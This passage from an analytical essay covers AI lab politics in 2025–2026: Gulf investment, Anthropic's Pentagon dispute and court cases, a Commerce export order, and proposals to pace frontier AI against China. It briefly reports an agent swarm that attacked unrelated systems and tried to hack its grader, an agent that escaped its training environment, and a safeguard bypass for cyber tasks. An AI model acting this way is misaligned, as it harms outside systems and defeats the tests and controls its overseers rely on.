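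Sherwood News objected that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies with a history of human rights violations, and that Washington would in effect have to approve another country's "sovereign" AI project. OpenAI can answer the first objection by pointing to American oversight, but that oversight strengthens the second. American officials would also have more reason to stop chips from reaching China than to protect Emirati dissidents.

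### Anthropic's Gulf memo

In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a Slack message obtained by WIRED, that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought it was difficult to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared this with his earlier argument that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

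Amodei reasoned that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He still opposed building large training clusters there because he thought that, unlike a purely financial stake, they would give authoritarian governments dangerous control over part of the AI supply chain. He acknowledged that investors might gain some influence through the prospect of further money, and proposed taking what Anthropic could get without concessions and refusing if investors later asked for any. That September, Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in its next funding round.

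Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* described the memo as a sign that AI companies with ethical reputations were abandoning their goals in the race for funding. Amodei could reply that a minority shareholder in Qatar does not get to decide how Claude works. Anthropic also banned Chinese-owned customers, at some cost to itself, in the same month it announced the Qatari investment. Both decisions fit a rule of keeping the technology away from autocrats while letting them share in the profits. But the rule offers less protection than it seems to, because autocrats can use those profits to buy chips or a stake in a less careful lab.

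More seriously, this argument could justify taking money from almost anyone. If Anthropic must stay at the frontier to keep worse developers from leading, and the frontier keeps getting more expensive, each new compromise looks small beside the danger of falling behind. Amodei did reject building data centres in the Gulf, which OpenAI had already accepted.

Neither company treated the Gulf autocracies as it treated China. One reason, in Amodei's ranking, is that China can build frontier models and the Gulf states mostly cannot. On this view, a state is a rival when it is both repressive and able to build such models. That position is reasonable, but narrower than the claim that AI must be democratic.

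### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was already an important military supplier. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had been the first frontier lab to deploy models on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

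In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th.

Amodei began his statement by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He cited Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and its support for export controls as proof of its commitment. He then argued that in a few cases AI "can undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

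Amodei justified the two exceptions differently. On surveillance, he argued that obeying the law was not enough because the law had fallen behind the technology. The American government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. Amodei accepted lawful surveillance of foreigners, so the exception mainly protects Americans.

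His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, was mainly that AI was not yet reliable enough. He wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, and offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but it did not accept. He also wanted proper oversight, because he did not trust the weapons to show the judgement of professional troops. Better models and proper oversight would remove most of this objection.

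The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. It threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Amodei said had never been done to an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They are not quite contradictory, since a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about an unreliable supplier. But it would be odd for the government to force a supplier it suspects of sabotage to supply more.

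Amodei agreed that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and said the department was free to choose another supplier. Zvi notes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was willing either to keep its existing contract or to end it and help with the transition. He considers "all lawful use" highly unusual language for a contract.

Other critics thought Anthropic was already too close to the government. The Decoder reported that they pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic's two exceptions don't clearly rule out that kind of work.

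### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the military needs strong AI because "potential adversaries" are building it into their systems, and that OpenAI also wanted to calm the dispute between the government and the labs. OpenAI asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and told the government it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

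OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But OpenAI accepted the general permission that Anthropic had refused.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad military use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance at home | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
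| Autonomous weapons | None without a person in the loop, for now | AI may not direct weapons on its own where law or policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Mainly rules on use, as OpenAI describes other labs' contracts | Contract terms, OpenAI's own safety software, cloud-only access and staff with security clearance |

The weapons clause is weaker than a ban because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", without a date, which leaves room for a dispute.

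OpenAI relied more on engineering. It runs its models only in the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after it loses contact, but less so for a weapon with a good connection, which could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. OpenAI would then depend on its monitoring software and staff to notice such use.

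The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention bought data, which was Amodei's main example. On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording that covers "commercially acquired" information. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These changes largely closed the gap Amodei had described, though the government could still argue about what counts as "intentional". They also show that the Pentagon would accept a specific limit on surveillance, at least alongside the words "all lawful purposes".

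The dispute soured relations between OpenAI and Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei described some of Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". On 5 March, he apologised for its tone. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said the same day that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms.

Both men were defending democracy, but they meant different things by it. OpenAI holds that elected governments make the laws and companies should work within them while negotiating safeguards. This works badly if AI makes abuses possible faster than legislators can forbid them. Amodei wanted to protect liberties that a government could erode without breaking the law. His approach gives more say to an unelected company, and he lists such companies among the dangers himself. That matters less when the company only declines to sell, because the government can buy elsewhere, as it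 did within a day. If only one lab had a frontier model, it could veto the government's use of one by refusing to sell.

The refusal is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's new safety policy, which took effect on the day Hegseth met Amodei and dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Two days later, Anthropic refused some military uses even though a competitor was likely to take the work. Like the ban on Chinese-owned customers, this refusal lost Anthropic sales, but the company remained at the frontier of AI development.

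### Two courts disagree

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump had already told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and that most customers were therefore unaffected. The company later said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business.

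Hegseth had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, and she thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair process, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

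A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. The judges were reviewing a decision under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and did not have to decide whether Anthropic's limits were good.

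The worry about shutdowns is reasonable, but it also applies to OpenAI. OpenAI fully controls the safety software around its models and can update it, so its models might also refuse at a bad moment. The Pentagon could answer that a refusal was less likely because OpenAI had agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes. Even so, the Pentagon's willingness to accept OpenAI's controls somewhat supports Lin's view that the government was punishing a critic.

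On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

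The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands for now, but Lin's ruling allows other agencies to use it and contractors to use it outside their Pentagon work. Observers expected the government to appeal. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models.

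### The order against foreign users

While the lawsuits were under way, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic itself. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the company to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House official, warned that users should expect to have to prove their citizenship, LBC reported.

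The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about a way around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. It called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

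Anthropic had long asked Washington to use export controls to keep chips from China. The Commerce Department was now using export law to control who could use a finished model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as unprecedented. The order applied equally to Chinese military hackers and to civilians in allied countries such as Canada. Amodei's entente strategy had relied on offering allies a share of AI's benefits, but an ally that could suddenly lose access would have a reason to build its own models or buy Chinese ones.

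Nationality was also a poor match for the danger as Anthropic described it, because a trick that gets past a model's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Commerce may have chosen export law because it let the department act immediately, without new legislation. The order met neither of the requests Amodei had made of governments in *The Adolescence of Technology*, to intervene as "surgically" as possible and to impose the least burden necessary.

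Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. During the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

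## The 2026 proposals to slow down without losing to China

In June 2026, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models. That same month, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. By 30 November, Amodei was proposing limits on how fast AI improves, and Altman was proposing limits on how capable it becomes. Amodei still thought it mattered a great deal who built powerful AI first. He wanted American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China.

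### From disclosure to binding rules

Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws. Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created a lot of work and still missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei thought the dangers were now clear, above all because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding weaknesses in software.

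Amodei modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei, whose company was fighting the administration in court, also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. He added that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

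In the same essay, Amodei revised his 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other with AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and protect their citizens' liberties, a condition that the 2024 plan lacked. Less democratic countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. To show how much was at stake, he compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

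His testing rules could delay a particular model, but he did not yet propose slowing the whole field, and he did not discuss how much the rules might reduce America's lead.

On 28 July, 1,134 people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably held shares that would lose value if progress slowed. Staff at one lab can't slow the others down, so employees of competing labs had good reason to appeal to a government together.

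### Amodei's September plan

Amodei borrowed the letter's title for *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on the weekend of 12 September. He wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. He also feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

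The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not blame OpenAI alone, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

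China appears in neither reason. Both concern what American labs might do by accident, which was Anthropic's original fear.

Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thought nobody could have used the extra time well in 2023, since the models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it on alignment. Governments could use the time too. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion the Carnegie Endowment published that week, Leicht and Singer (2026) warned that most institutions can't keep up with AI's pace.

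His plan had three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab gives outside experts, such as the staff of the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models themselves.
2. Democratic coordination. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
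3. Global coordination. The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Evaluators come first because no lab will slow down for long if it suspects the others are cheating. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The second step needs the government's help because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break competition law.

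Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. In February it had dropped its promise to pause alone, and the September plan did not restore that promise. Letting evaluators in could embarrass a lab but need not slow it down much. Amodei wanted to make slowing down a collective decision, so that no company would fall behind by doing it.

### How far a lead allows a country to slow down

The same reasoning applies between countries, but Amodei did not expect to be able to bind China the same way. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?*, a newsletter post written in response, that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead.

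Amodei thought a Chinese lead would be disastrous whether or not Chinese projects kept control of their AI systems. They "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", so they might lose control. If they kept it, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. By this argument, better safety work in China would not make a Chinese lead acceptable.

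Amodei had given an earlier version of the rule in an interview with ChinaTalk. He agreed with opponents of AI legislation that if America slowed down, China would jump ahead. He thought the best way to be both ahead and careful was to use export controls to build a lead. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months of it on safety, though he admitted that this might be futile.

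An example shows how the limit works. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, counting a month as the progress that they make in a month at full speed, and that Chinese companies normally advance at the same rate. If the Americans drop to half speed and the Chinese do not, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. In general, a lead of L months lasts

T = L / (c − u)

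months, where u is the American speed and c the Chinese speed, both as fractions of the original pace. The formula applies as long as China is moving faster.

In those 16 months, the Americans make eight months' progress, which gives them eight extra months for safety work. They would gain the same eight months by stopping completely, which would use up the lead in eight months, or by working at three-quarter speed, which would use it up in 32. As long as the rival moves at the Americans' original pace, the time gained equals the lead.

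| American companies at half speed, starting eight months ahead | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| China carries on as before | 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Export controls slow China by a quarter | 0.75 | 32 months | 16 months |
| China speeds up by a quarter | 1.25 | About 11 months | About 5 months |
| China gets two-fifths of its progress by copying American work | 0.8 | About 27 months | About 13 months |
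| China also agrees to half speed | 0.5 | Indefinitely | No limit |

These figures are illustrative, but an eight-month lead over a rival that does not slow down would not give Amodei the extra year or two he wanted. He would need a longer lead, a slower rival or an agreement. Anthropic had argued in May that tighter export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about what he wanted. So for Amodei, denying chips to China is part of the case for slowing down at home, because the controls give American companies the time to do it.

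The row on copying draws on *America First*, a newsletter post about the release of a model by the Chinese lab Moonshot. The post says that if open models elsewhere depend heavily on American advances, slowing the American labs would slow their followers too. It also says that labs could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much, which would leave followers less to copy. The post acknowledges that this is speculation. Copying can also shorten the lead, because a thief who steals a finished model catches up by months at once.

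The calculation favors Amodei's plan in one respect, because it assumes the Americans can use up their whole lead. That would leave them level with China, a situation he had called dangerous in January 2025. In his ChinaTalk example he used only a quarter of the lead, which would be two months of the eight here.

The lead is also hard to measure. Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May 2026, but Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models in July. Labs keep some of their strongest models private, so public comparisons may miss part of the gap. And if AI is speeding up its own development, eight months of progress could mean a much larger difference in ability in 2027 than in 2025, so each month of delay would give up more of the lead.

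### Waiting periods and a limit on superintelligence

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. He still rejected stopping or pausing because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and because he wanted AI's benefits and thought careful developers could build it safely. But he now outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei reported that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended steps similar to the first step in his September plan.

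For the speed limit, he suggested that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a lab normally produced such a model every six months and made no progress on the next one while it waited, a 60-day wait would slow it to about three-quarters of its former speed. An eight-month national lead would then last 32 months if China kept its current pace. A 90-day wait would slow the lab to two-thirds speed, and the lead would last 24 months. The real effect would be smaller, because a lab would surely find something useful to do while it waited.

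Anthropic adopted a shorter wait on its own. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It was also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. These steps reduce Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google more than America's lead over China, because the other American labs can keep going. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days suggests that Anthropic was willing to wait longer if its competitors had to wait too.

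OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman had already replied to Amodei's September essay. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping. He warned against losing control of AI and against letting a few organisations control it. That month he also asked the United Nations Security Council for shared standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated 21 September, called for compatible national and international standards and common ways to measure AI and report incidents, led by the United States. It also listed building "an automated AI researcher", the development that most worried Amodei, among the company's main goals.

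In October Altman described three possible ways to develop superintelligence safely to OpenAI's staff, as reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The Chinese business site Huxiu summarised them in *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026):

- An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the leading developers once their models reach certain thresholds.
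- The main labs merge, which Altman called the "Demis" plan.
- One company gets so far ahead that it can stop everyone else, which he called the "Eliezer" plan, apparently after the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Altman preferred the international body and rejected the third option. The merger plan resembles the old stop-and-assist clause and is named after the man OpenAI's founders most feared in 2015. But according to Huxiu, Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind Anthropic and others while everyone worked out an agreement. He hoped to settle on a direction within a year.

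In November Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier labs accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

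They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A single number would make limits easier to compare across labs if they all used the same text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, but he offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

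Altman and Brockman's proposal treats foreign competition more gently than Amodei's essays do. OpenAI described commercial, national and human "lenses" for looking at AI. Under the national lens, it wrote that countries have a growing security stake in building the most capable systems. A commitment for "every frontier lab" would include Chinese labs. However, Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that refused.

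Amodei bases how far to slow down on China's progress, whereas Altman and Brockman base how far to go on people's ability to stay in control. These approaches could conflict if a Chinese lab was about to catch up and American labs did not yet have the safeguards to go further. Amodei's September rule would then give American labs no more room to slow down, but OpenAI's commitment, taken literally, would require them to wait. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman's remarks in October suggest that waiting would be hard, but OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

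### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but President Trump spent that week insisting that America had to win. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the online magazine UnHerd.

Amodei can answer that his rule is designed to prevent this, because the slowdown ends when the lead does. The rule works only if someone measures the lead correctly and the rules can change quickly. Suppose Congress believes the lead is eight months and requires half speed for 16 months, but the lead is really four. China catches up after eight months, and by the end the United States is four months behind. A law would therefore need regular reviews of China's progress and a way to end the slowdown early. The companies would have an incentive to exaggerate that progress so that they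 could speed up.

The objection also assumes that China will carry on at full speed. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that a country considering pacing should also make a serious effort to get China to hold back in return. This matters because the lead stays the same if both countries slow equally, as the last row of the table shows.

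The limit is a weak argument against rules that barely slow anyone. Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 that testing and disclosure would shorten America's lead by days. Waiting periods of two or three months would shorten it much more, so Leavy's objection applies best to that part of Amodei's plan.

### Is the Chinese threat asserted or shown?

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei moves too quickly from a Chinese lead to military domination. He says one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories, or more hospitals and offices that use AI. An advantage matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling its weapons through cyberattacks it can't detect or recover from. Even with the better model, a country still needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers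 to build and use drones.

The argument needs evidence that a lead of a few months decides wars, and Amodei's own comparison in June does not provide it. His swordsmen were three years behind, but a slowdown that went slightly too far would leave the United States only months behind. If a decisive lead takes years, American companies have more room to slow down than Amodei allows.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his assumption that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese government. The criticism is not quite fair, because Amodei names the alignment risks of Chinese projects before he mentions domination. But if loss of control is the likelier outcome, the Chinese government has much the same reason to fear it as the American government does, and that is a basis for an agreement.

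*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a better reason to worry about a Chinese lead than Amodei does, and one that does not require China to conquer anyone. The writer has the impression that far fewer people in China understand the risk from misaligned superintelligence well. Because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. A large American lead would at least allow a slowdown at the crucial moment, though the writer doubts that the Americans would use it that way. *China won't win the AI race*, a LessWrong post, questions how much worse a Chinese victory would be and calls the Chinese state only "mildly more authoritarian" than the American one. It grants that AI could help governments entrench their power through surveillance and armed robots, but some people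 fear this from the United States as well.

Bauschard also repeats a warning from critics of the 2024 essays that a large American lead could provoke an attack. According to a March 2025 report he cites, if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Amodei counts a longer lead as extra time for safety, but Chinese officials may not believe the Americans are using it that way.

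### Who sets the pace

Anthropic stood to gain from many of the rules Amodei proposed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares, and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A speed limit that applies equally to every lab tends to keep the leader in front. Karpf opposed industry self-regulation and thought people should take Amodei seriously enough "to stop entrusting him with so much power".

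David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei's motives, but if Karpf is right, the remedy is a regulator that the labs don't control. Amodei's November plan goes some way towards that, since it asks for a law and gives outsiders access to the labs. Its details will matter more than his motives. A law that only very rich companies could afford to obey would protect Anthropic. It would get much less protection from a law that applied only to frontier models and let outside experts set the tests.

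Huxiu reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic expected to set up a frontier AI standards body around the end of 2026 but disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others. If the labs control the tests, Karpf's complaint will be hard to answer.

The limit based on China could serve the industry too, because any lab that dislikes a particular restriction on the pace of development can claim that China is closer than regulators think. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives promoted the idea of a race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had used the danger of Chinese domination to argue against safety regulation.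 Amodei uses that danger more narrowly, to decide how much the country can regulate AI without losing to China.

### Bringing China in

Amodei lists global coordination third, although he wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. His critics on this point think China should be involved from the start. Pause AI, a campaign group quoted in Astral Codex Ten, wants an international pause under a treaty that China signs, enforced well enough to assure each country that the others have stopped. In mid-September, the Center for American Progress urged the U.S. and Chinese governments to discuss pacing in the AI dialogue they had planned for that month (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It suggested that they define the most urgent safety concerns and share some research, so that competition would not prevent either country from keeping AI under human control.

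These critics have the stronger case on timing, because American companies acting alone can slow down for only as long as their lead lasts. An agreement with China would remove that limit and make export controls less necessary as a way of buying time. Amodei could reply that an agreement nobody can verify is worse than none, because the side that keeps it would fall behind the side that cheats. Placing evaluators inside American labs first would give negotiators something to offer and some experience of which checks work. Inspectors would need similar access to Chinese labs, and each government would worry about what the other's inspectors might learn.

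Two aims in Amodei's third step may also conflict. He wants to negotiate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Jeffrey Ding had already objected, in response to Anthropic's 2028 paper, that chip controls make cooperation harder. If the United States refused to discuss the controls at all, it would also have less to trade for Chinese restraint.

The two governments made some progress in September, when Xi Jinping visited the White House and the Trump administration announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident reached Chinese computers. The hotline does not oblige either country to slow down or let anyone inspect its labs.

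Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail.

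Three days before the summit, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival and has goals that conflict with what people want. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the article did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

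Chinese developers have shown little sign of wanting to wait. Zhipu, a leading Chinese lab, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to expect AGI but don't yet take superintelligence seriously. *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, September 2026) looked for Chinese counterparts to the American executives' essays on losing control of AI and concluded that Chinese labs were not writing them. If Chinese developers don't expect AI to go far beyond human ability, they will see a limit on how far it may go as a solution to an American problem and will have little reason to give up progress for it.

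## What each rival justified, and why the rival changed

OpenAI and Anthropic feared Google, careless developers and China for different reasons, and each fear supported different policies.

| | Google | Careless developers | Authoritarian states, above all China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | One profit-seeking company controls AGI | A lab loses control of its AI or releases it too soon | A government uses AGI to dominate other countries and its own people |
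| Remedy | A nonprofit lab that shares its research | Safety methods and policies that other labs copy, then rules for all of them | Chip controls, lab security and a lead for democracies |
| Could the lab yield to a better project? | Yes, under OpenAI's 2018 Charter | In principle, but Anthropic promised to pause, not to step aside | Not to the rival, though labs in democracies could merge |
| What it implied for speed | Keep up with Google, but avoid a last-minute race | Pause when safeguards fall behind (until February 2026) | Stay ahead, and slow down by no more than the lead |
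| What it implied for regulation | The founders relied mainly on their own board and Charter | Binding rules for every lab | Strict rules on exports, and rules at home only if they don't cost the lead |

The columns overlap in practice. OpenAI also worried about careless developers when it asked the Senate in 2023 to require licences, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on keeping chips from China but not on US regulation.

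The choice of rival matters a great deal for regulation. American law can hold Google or a careless American lab to the same rules as the lab that asks for them. It can keep chips from a Chinese lab but can't make that lab test its models. So a safety law can look fair when the rival is American but self-defeating when the rival is Chinese, even if it would prevent the same accidents either way.

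The choice of rival also affects how much danger a lab should accept to win. A company beaten by a decent competitor loses money and prestige, but if losing means living under a foreign dictatorship, a much riskier attempt to win can seem worthwhile.

### A model of racing against a hated rival

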